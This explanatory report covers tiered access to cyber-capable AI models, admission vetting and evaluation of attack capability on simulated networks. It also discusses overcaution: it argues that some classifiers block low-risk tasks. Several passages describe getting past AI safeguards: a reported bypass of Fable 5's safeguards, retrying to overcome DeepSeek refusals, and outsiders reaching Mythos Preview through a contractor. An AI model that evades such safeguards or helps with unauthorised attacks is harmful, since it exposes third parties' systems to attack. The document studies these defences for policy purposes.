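Fable 5 probably blocks some tasks that are not worth blocking, because weaker models can do them too and the block protects very little. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Many of them found the same flaws that Fable had found, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, and that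 its safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous.

### Training a permissive version

Switching off a classifier leaves the model's own trained refusals in place. The developer can train a second version that refuses less and send approved users' requests to it, while everyone else uses the ordinary model. The developer continues monitoring because the second version will answer many requests that the ordinary one would have refused.

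OpenAI reached this design in stages. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also offered an invitation-only programme for researchers who needed a more permissive model. In April, OpenAI added tiers and gave the highest tier access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to TechInformed, OpenAI had trained this version further for defensive work, including reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code).

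OpenAI presented the scheme as more open than Glasswing. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI's tiers let more people in at the middle level, but it still had to choose who entered the top one, and it initially offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

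By May the scheme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

- **GPT-5.5 by default** has the standard safeguards.
- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access** is the same model with fewer refusals from classifiers, for verified defenders.
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** is the permissive version, for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing.

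OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for its highest tier, mainly to refuse less. It did not intend the model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, or expect it to do better on every cybersecurity test. Glasswing partners, by contrast, got a model that was more capable than anything the public could use. OpenAI's approach is better for the wider public, who keep nearly all of the model's ability for other work.

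OpenAI's safeguards still block vetted users from the theft of login details, the deployment of malicious software, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding inside a system or keeping access to it.

#### Daybreak

OpenAI later brought its cyber models into a programme called Daybreak. In August it added two tiers and a new permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive tasks, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 organisations and workspaces had access by early September. GPT-6 Cyber had followed by November, and a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches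 Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes it as able to find and exploit flaws.

OpenAI committed $1 billion to Daybreak access, training and support for defenders with small budgets, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. The commitment is in credit for OpenAI's own products, which it wants defenders to use within six months. It is ten times what Anthropic offered for Glasswing, though each company values its services at its own prices.

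Some outside evidence suggests that defenders benefit. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a November report by two European Union cybersecurity bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, on a review that used frontier models, including OpenAI's, to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of those as genuine. This is good evidence that the models find real problems, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws the default models, with their ordinary safeguards, would have found.

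Small organisations may never use a permissive model themselves. OpenAI's April action plan proposed reaching hospitals, schools and water utilities through managed security providers, companies that run other organisations' defences. TechInformed points out that this makes the providers partly responsible for preventing misuse. Attackers already target the remote-management software these companies rely on, and abuse of such software made up 26% of detections in one security firm's data. A provider with access to both a permissive model and hundreds of clients' networks would be an attractive target.

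### One request at three levels

Suppose the hospital's security team has fixed a published flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and wants to test the fix. The team asks a model for a program that exploits the flaw, with instructions. OpenAI has published examples of how its models respond to this kind of request.

Under the default safeguards, the team may get a notice that the system has flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, with an invitation to apply for Trusted Access. Or the model may decline to write the attack and offer a safer alternative, such as a scanner that checks which version of the software the hospital is running. The scanner would show whether the update is installed, but not whether the update stops the attack.

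With Trusted Access, the same GPT-5.5 model writes a small vulnerable server, a program that attacks it, and instructions. It also offers to add a repaired server for comparison. The team can then watch the attack succeed before the repair and fail after it, without touching the hospital's website.

The team then asks each model to run the attack against the live website, using a harmless command that reports which operating system the server runs. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and suggests identifying the affected software and updating it. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program that examines the site, tries the attack and saves the results. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5-Cyber reports success against a local test server, so the example shows that it will help with the attack but doesn't show it breaking into a live site.

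The second request doesn't prove that the hospital owns the website. A criminal using the hospital's account could enter a different address and give the same instruction. At this level, OpenAI has to rely on what it learned about the user beforehand, the limits it set on approved work, and its monitoring of the account. OpenAI chose these examples itself, and we can't tell from them how often each level refuses legitimate work.

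### Choosing a design

The table compares the main cases. Prices are per million input and output tokens.

| Case | Users | Capability | Safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 50 Glasswing organisations | The whole model | Not specified on the programme's page | Defensive work; $25/$125, with credits |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Everyone | The whole model except high-risk cyber work and most biology research | Classifiers, with fallback to Opus | $8/$40 |
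| Mythos 5.2, Defense Access | Security staff, software maintainers, individual researchers | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Relaxed for cyber; biology safeguards stay on | Data retention, with some exemptions |
| Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access | Penetration-testing firms and in-house teams | Authorised break-ins, exploit development | More relaxed for cyber; biology safeguards stay on | As above; up to 75 users |
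| Mythos 5.2, Specialized Access | Teams testing systems such as power grids | High-risk tests of critical infrastructure | Most relaxed for cyber; biology safeguards stay on | As above; up to 25 users |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Code review, malware analysis, testing repairs | Fewer classifier refusals | Authorised systems only |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Penetration testing, controlled attacks | Most permissive training | Stronger verification and account controls |
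| GPT-6.2 Astra | Paying ChatGPT and API users | The whole model except some security work | Tighter cyber safeguards | $8/$40; Daybreak is a separate programme |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, late October | Cyber defenders | Preview of the model | Not specified by TecAdmin | Generally available from 10 November |

Withholding a model is the easiest design to control, and it makes the most sense when the developer has no classifiers it trusts, as was the case for Anthropic in April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Everyone else lost out during the delay, but Anthropic used the time to build the safeguards that allowed the release. Withholding a general-purpose model permanently is much harder to defend, since most of what people lose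 access to is harmless.

A shared model gives the public those harmless uses, but its classifiers have to withstand any user's attempts to bypass them. One reliable bypass could give every user the capability that the developer meant to restrict. A fallback is worth adding because it lets the developer set the classifiers cautiously with less disruption to honest users, although it doesn't help with requests that the classifiers miss.

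With permissive versions, and with shared models whose safeguards are lifted, much of the risk shifts from individual requests to compromised accounts. Suppose each approved organisation has an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker into its account. For n organisations, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>. This is 5% for the 50 or so organisations that started Glasswing, 18% for the roughly 200 that Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* counted in June, and 86% for the 2,000 in Daybreak. The 0.1% is invented, and many Daybreak users have only mainline models, but the calculation is a good argument for keeping the most permissive tier small even when every member is honest.

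A developer should expect some accounts in a large tier to fall into the wrong hands, and should plan its response. OpenAI's April plan includes several responses short of a ban, such as stricter blocking, lower usage limits, a requirement to log in again, or a move to a lower tier. These are useful because a developer would want strong evidence before cutting off a hospital's security team in the middle of an attack, but could reasonably ask the team to log in again on suspicion alone.

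## Deciding who is admitted to a restricted tier

A developer that relaxes its safeguards for some users has to judge people it will probably never meet. No check reveals what an applicant intends, so developers combine several that each make lying harder or harm easier to trace. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the current application form for organisations, states that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

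### Identity and employer

Anthropic asks individuals for a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. OpenAI also checks identity documents, and turns down anyone under 18. A developer that knows who its users are can ban a person instead of an email address, and can give the police a name. Identity checks make users accountable, but they don't show that users mean well. A criminal with no record can pass them, and a gang can pay someone with no record to apply.

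An employer can discipline the applicant and answer for the work. Anthropic asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, and accepts only one application from each, submitted by an owner or administrator of the account. It wants much more before it grants Red Team Access, its tier for authorised break-ins:

| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| In-house team | Proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty at least 12 months old; the team's name, leader and size; confirmation that tests have advance approval; and certified staff, published work or a redacted test report |
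| Testing firm with a public record | Any one of: authority to issue CVE numbers, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation |
| Smaller testing firm | All of: registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent redacted contract, test report or client reference |
| Government team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security programme |

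CVE is a public catalogue of software flaws, and a CVE credit names whoever reported a flaw. A capable attacker could set up a firm, which costs little in many countries, and earn a credit by reporting a minor flaw. Firms must also attest that they run background checks, use company-controlled devices and limit outbound network traffic, but an attestation is only the firm's word. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval.

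### Purpose and authority

OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security skills and the defensive work it plans to do. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their work, and those who want Specialized Access, its top tier, must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Applicants can lie convincingly, so their descriptions are more useful after admission, as a baseline for monitoring. If a hospital that applied to analyse malicious software starts probing a bank's website, the developer has a reason to intervene.

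Permission matters more in security testing than in most work, because breaking into a system is a crime unless its owner consents. OpenAI limits its programme to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Both companies rely largely on the applicant's word about systems the companies have not seen.

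Applicants can sometimes prove by technical means that they control an account or system. Anthropic already requires applicants who reach Claude through certain cloud providers to run a command showing that they administer the account. Similarly, a developer could ask a hospital to place a code on its website before the site is tested. This would not work as well for a records system that runs on a supplier's servers, because the hospital would need the supplier's written consent.

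### Securing the account

A stolen login lets an attacker skip every earlier check. Attackers usually steal logins by phishing, which means sending a link to a fake sign-in page and collecting what the victim types. A passkey prevents this because the user's device proves that it holds a secret without sending it, and does so only for the genuine site.

OpenAI confirms that since 1 June 2026 it has required individuals who use its most capable and permissive cyber models to sign in with a phishing-resistant method, by turning on a setting called Advanced Account Security. Organisations may instead attest that their single sign-on system resists phishing. Individuals could at first use passkeys stored in software, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*. OpenAI then required every individual in the programme to have at least one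 physical security key. It first set the deadline at 1 September and later gave it as 1 October. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager no longer satisfies the rule, because the secret must stay on the physical key.

Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in for its two higher tiers. On 15 December 2026, it will extend this rule to Defense Access, its lowest tier, and stop accepting long-lived API keys (the passwords that programs use) in that tier.

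Strong sign-in keeps out people who have stolen a password, but not a dishonest employee or malicious software on a computer that is already logged in. It can also lock out honest users. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes having access since April through a work email address that was not eligible for Advanced Account Security. The user opened a personal account at support's suggestion and passed the document check, but OpenAI still refused to verify the account.

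### Contract, renewal and removal

Under the August version of OpenAI's participant terms, the person who applies for an organisation attests to four things:

- The answers are accurate and complete, as far as the applicant knows after reasonable enquiry.
- The applicant has authority to sign and has obtained all internal approvals.
- The applicant will tell OpenAI promptly, in writing, if an answer is or becomes untrue.
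- The organisation accepts the legal terms.

A false answer is a material breach of contract. The organisation may give access only to its own staff who need it, and only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". It may not share its credentials with outsiders, or share or sell the capabilities without written consent. It must report suspected unauthorised use immediately. If someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms and this harms third parties, the organisation must pay for the harm, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply.

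A bank has assets to lose and lawyers who read contracts, so these terms give it strong reasons to be careful. They do little to deter a criminal who has false papers or is beyond the reach of the courts. Unlimited liability could also discourage a small charity that would use the model well.

OpenAI can, at its sole discretion, suspend or end access without a refund, or demand more documents first. Anthropic also reserves sole discretion to review, narrow or withdraw access, but only if it sees activity that violates its policies. Developers need some discretion because an attack can be finished within hours, before they could complete a hearing that can take weeks. Even if a developer removes a user immediately, the user keeps any attack program they have already saved.

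Access depends on continuing to meet certain conditions, and neither company's help pages set a regular date for renewing approval. An individual who turns off Advanced Account Security can lose OpenAI's approval and must then repeat the identity check, with no guarantee of getting back in. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reports losing access in July only because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. These conditions reveal a weak login or a lapsed subscription, but not that a tester has changed jobs or that a client's permission has expired. Yearly renewal would reveal a job change sooner, and permission to test a client's systems could end on the same day as the test.

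### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an unapproved group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report of 21 April, says the members belonged to a private Discord channel that gathers information about unreleased models. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, which helped the group get access, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group had reportedly used the model continuously for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

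The group never applied, so better vetting of applicants would not have stopped it. A developer also has to vet its suppliers' staff and make sure that no one can use a model just by knowing its address. Two weeks of continuous use suggests that Anthropic was not checking the accounts in use against its list of approved ones, or that the group was using a login that looked legitimate. Tech Brew (2026) points out that the group had access to the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did.

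### Why biology programmes admit fewer people

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, describes two programs that give vetted users access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The Cyber Verification Program has published criteria and accepts individuals. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but by December high demand was delaying Red Team decisions. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals safeguards suited to research and development. Anthropic built it with the US government and had enrolled only its first participants by September. The announcement did not include admission criteria. Other biologists and chemists had to use the weaker Opus models, as Anthropic had told them in August.

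OpenAI is also stricter in the life sciences. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI looks at their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

The difference is justified because the owner of a computer system can consent to an attack on it, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. In biology, the nearest equivalent to permission is approval from a biosafety committee, and the nearest equivalent to a secure account is a laboratory that inspectors can visit. Both belong to institutions, so an independent biologist can offer very little proof. Publishing the admission criteria would at least let small laboratories prepare.

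### Three applicants

A strict rule that every applicant needs an employer would exclude an independent researcher who lives on bug bounties. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept individuals, but normally only for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, so she would normally be unable to get help writing a full exploit. CVE credits, a bounty profile and a letter from the maintainers of a project she has helped could take the place of an employer. The published rules of a bounty programme would show which systems she may test. An open-source foundation could also sponsor her, and its endorsement would be more credible if it risked losing its own access. Under Anthropic's criteria, she might even become eligible for Red Team Access by registering a company and earning one CVE credit in its name, though Anthropic would learn little from this beyond what her existing credits already showed.

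A bank's security team passes the early checks easily because it has a registered employer, security certificates, managed devices and named staff. It has more difficulty showing that it has authority to test every target, because some of the bank's systems run on a cloud supplier's servers and its payments cross a network shared with other banks. The bank can't consent to attacks on either by itself, so a strict reviewer would refuse those targets unless the owners provided letters authorising the tests and listing the systems and dates. To test the shared payment network, the bank would probably also need Specialized Access, and Anthropic reviews every application for that tier with the US government. A subsidiary with its own Claude organisation must apply separately.

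A public hospital outside the United States that pays a contractor to test its defences, for example, could not have obtained Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic offered the model only to a set of US organisations. By December, Anthropic's programme rules did not list this requirement. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and does not name the excluded regions on its help pages.

The contractor is the larger obstacle, because neither company's rules let the hospital lend its access to an outside testing firm. Anthropic wants the firm to join the programme and then get separate approval to offer a managed service. In that service, the firm's staff run the model and the hospital sees only finished work that they have reviewed. By Anthropic's own targets, a firm with neither approval would need about three weeks to get both. OpenAI directs firms that serve customers to a partner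 programme.

The paperwork may also be difficult. Anthropic's examples of accepted accreditations include CHECK, a British government scheme, and FedRAMP, an American one. The contractor could offer its own country's equivalent. The hospital could supply an entry in a national register of critical infrastructure, a letter from its health ministry, and a contract naming the firm, the systems and the dates. OpenAI's terms exempt government bodies from promising to cover third parties' losses if the law forbids such a promise, so the hospital might also have to prove that it counts as a government body.

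### Who gets refused

Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it refuses or how its vetted users are spread across countries. All eleven outside partners that Anthropic named when it launched Project Glasswing are based in the United States. Axios gives no breakdown of the companies and governments that had joined by June.

Most of the evidence on refusals comes from complaints on OpenAI's forum. In the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant passed the document check but then got a message that OpenAI could not verify their identity or that the account was ineligible. Another post in the thread describes instant approval from Anthropic. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a self-described certified bug bounty hunter, reports that the identity check kept failing. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*,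 a user who had passed the check months earlier could no longer pass it, and support would not explain or override the result.

People whose applications succeed rarely post about it, so we can't judge from these complaints how common refusals are. But some of the problems were OpenAI's fault. The company admits it removed some Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting an error in its verification process. It apologised and told the people affected to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

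### Choosing winners

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers", and the word fits the launch of Project Glasswing. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had access to Mythos Preview from the first day. A smaller rival without access had to compete against firms that could find flaws faster. Axios suggests watching whether companies with access start building products that others can't match.

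OpenAI argues that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that access should instead depend on verification, signs of trustworthiness and accountability (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Common rules are fairer than a list of chosen partners, but OpenAI still makes judgements. For example, it considers how far an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity "ecosystem", which a large vendor can demonstrate more easily than a town's water company can. However, OpenAI states that no purchase guarantees access, and in *Apply for Daybreak access credits* it invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to seek subsidies.

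Intermediaries could spread the advantage more widely. TechRadar reports that OpenAI lets approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build its cyber capabilities into their own products. This helps a hospital that buys one of those products, but OpenAI still chooses which sellers have the advantage. TechInformed lists sector bodies among the intermediaries in OpenAI's April plan. They would better answer the charge of favouritism because they usually serve a whole industry and don't compete with their members, but they would need money and staff to run such a service.

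Published criteria also help because a refused firm can see from Anthropic's list what evidence to obtain. An attacker can do the same, but the risk seems worth taking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as an accreditation that the reviewer can confirm with the issuer.

One reason to allow appeals is that most refused applicants will be honest whenever criminals are rare and reviewers make even occasional mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people apply and 20 of them are criminals. If reviewers catch 80% of the criminals and wrongly refuse 5% of everyone else, they refuse 16 criminals, admit the other four, and refuse 499 honest applicants. About 97% of the people refused are therefore honest.

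In August, OpenAI did not let applicants retry or appeal after a failed verification. By November it let some applicants try again, but its support staff still could not override a decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets anyone reapply after seven days and, in the meantime, gives applicants a lower tier if they qualify for one. A board outside the company could hear independent appeals, which reapplying to the same company does not provide. The board could examine the evidence in confidence so that attackers would not learn how the checks work.

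## Testing what a model can do before a tier opens

Vetting will let in some dishonest users, so a developer needs to know how much harm such a user could do with the model before it opens a tier. It finds out through capability evaluations, which test the most a model can do with its safeguards off or reduced. The developer uses the results at a gate, a decision point that requires specified evidence before a model moves to the next stage or tier.

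If the developer can show that the model cannot do the dangerous task, it can open the tier without relying on safeguards. In 2024 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published a template for making this "inability" argument about cyberattacks. If the model can do the task, or the tests are inconclusive, the tier has to depend on safeguards, vetting and monitoring. The tests still help identify what the safeguards must stop.

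### From a harm to a test

A gang that wants to lock a hospital's patient records and already has one employee's login still has to find weaknesses, take over more powerful accounts and move from machine to machine until it reaches the records. A test of this threat should cover the whole sequence, but capture-the-flag exercises mostly test one skill at a time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticised these exercises for their limited realism and poor representation of defensive monitoring. AISI had therefore begun building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack.

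Testers then remove the model's refusals, because a refusal can hide an ability that someone will later find a way to use. The developer can switch off its classifiers for the test or supply a version that refuses less. Sometimes repeating the task is enough. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, and testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

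The model also needs the tools and computing that an attacker would give it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. The models could summarise earlier work when they ran out of space and, on most benchmarks, submit revised answers. Scores rose substantially in several subjects, including cybersecurity. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a small fixed budget can understate a newer model's ability more than an older one's.

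McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report performance across a range of budgets instead of giving a single score. This would suit tiered release because the low end of the range indicates what an attacker with little money could do, and the high end indicates what a well-funded group could do.

Finally, the developer runs the test many times and compares the results with a threshold it wrote down beforehand. It should leave a margin below the threshold, because users will find better prompts and tools after release. The margin has to be larger if the developer applies an old result to a new model. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that two later models exceeded that trend. A developer whose current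 model reaches half the threshold can't assume that a successor five months later will be below it.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts inside the network without any login. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move between machines until it reaches a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

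AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps, and never finished. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so AISI expected it to score higher with more tokens.

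Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved during development). The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in Cooling Tower before it reached the industrial part. A gate should therefore specify the exact checkpoint tested, since two versions with the same product name may differ in what they can do.

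OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder first reported 2 completions in 10 attempts, but AISI later reported 3. The Decoder also reported that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the whole range.

The Last Ones had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gave it access, but could not determine how well it would perform against good defences.

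#### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separate domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route to the target. To succeed, a model had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password.

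On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation.

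A mistake in the set-up let both models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they didn't have to break into its outer machines first. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and no human team was watching for intruders. But the NCSC thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

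CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, presents the result as support for OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical in cybersecurity. The result supports the part of the rating about working without human help, but OpenAI's definition of Critical also refers to many hardened real-world systems. Zero Energy is one simulated network, and the models entered it with accidental help.

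### What ten runs can show

If every run has the same chance of success and no run affects another, an exact 95% interval contains the success rates that remain plausible after the test. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would be equally rare.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Exact 95% interval |
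|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

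The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap widely. If both were equally good and had nine successes in 20 runs between them, their success counts would still differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The counts alone are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, although its success in Cooling Tower makes this more likely. Measuring completed steps helps, because a run that stops at step 30 gets more credit than one that stops at step 3.

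Opus 4.6 failed in all ten runs of The Last Ones. The highest success rate p that n failures in a row leave plausible, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If all ten runs fail, p, the upper bound on the success rate, is 26%. The bound is one-sided because after ten failures the only question is how high the rate might be. A model that could take over one network in four would be dangerous, and ten failures don't rule that out. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers need 299 runs without a success. For n runs without a success, p is roughly 3/n.

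At $85 a run, 299 runs of The Last Ones would cost about $25,000. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost for Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $128,000. Either sum is small for a company that could offer $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing partners, so a large developer can't use cost to justify stopping at ten runs.

#### Two ways to write the rule

A developer could write its gate as "we observed no success" or as "the 95% upper bound on the success rate is below 10%". The wording matters because a model that sometimes succeeds could pass the first rule by luck. The table shows what happens when every run fails, and how often a model with a true success rate of 10% would pass the first rule.

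| Runs | Upper bound if every run fails | Chance that a model with a 10% success rate shows no success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% | Almost zero |

Under the "no success observed" rule, a developer improves its chance of passing by testing less. Under the upper-bound rule, five or ten runs without a success are too few to pass, because the bound is still above 10%. The upper-bound rule is also fairer to a developer that tests thoroughly, because one success in 46 runs would fail the "no success observed" rule but still leave the upper bound just below 10%.

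The right limit on a model's success rate depends on how often an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 runs, which would cost $8,500 at $85 each. Against a real hospital, the true chance would be lower because failed attempts might alert the security team. Detection would be less of an obstacle for someone attacking thousands of poorly monitored networks. A low success rate is more reassuring for laboratory work, where each attempt can take weeks and use up materials.

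Three hundred runs on one network also reveal little about others. Mythos Preview's first checkpoint failed in Cooling Tower because of one part of the range and might have handled the rest well. Testers learn more by spreading their runs over several ranges. They can also save computing by stopping tests of a task once the estimate is precise and continuing where uncertainty is high, as Pilditch proposes in *Knowing When to Stop*.

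### A trial in a wet laboratory

AISI can closely simulate a computer network, but no simulation reproduces the hands-on skill that OpenAI considers a novice's main obstacle in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore ran a trial in a wet laboratory, where people handle living cells and chemicals. In the trial, the largest of its kind, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

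The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the assignment. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

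The five tasks represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assemble two pieces of DNA, produce a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells, and measure RNA. The researchers treated the middle three tasks as the core sequence. Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

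The trial found no significant difference, though other measures slightly favoured the group with models. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

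The null result is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer did. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the core sequence includes a 2.62-fold increase, which would raise a 6.6% completion rate to about 17%.

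These models would have passed a gate that required "no significant uplift" but failed one that required the trial to rule out a doubling. The first rule has the same flaw as "no success observed", because a trial that is too small is likely to find nothing.

A later model would need its own evidence even if the trial had been ten times larger. At the start, participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, errors that better models may stop making. Users may also get better at using models. About 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for advice, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

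The trial was easier than a real attempt because the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. Real completion rates would therefore probably be lower, but we can't tell from this how much a newer model would raise them.

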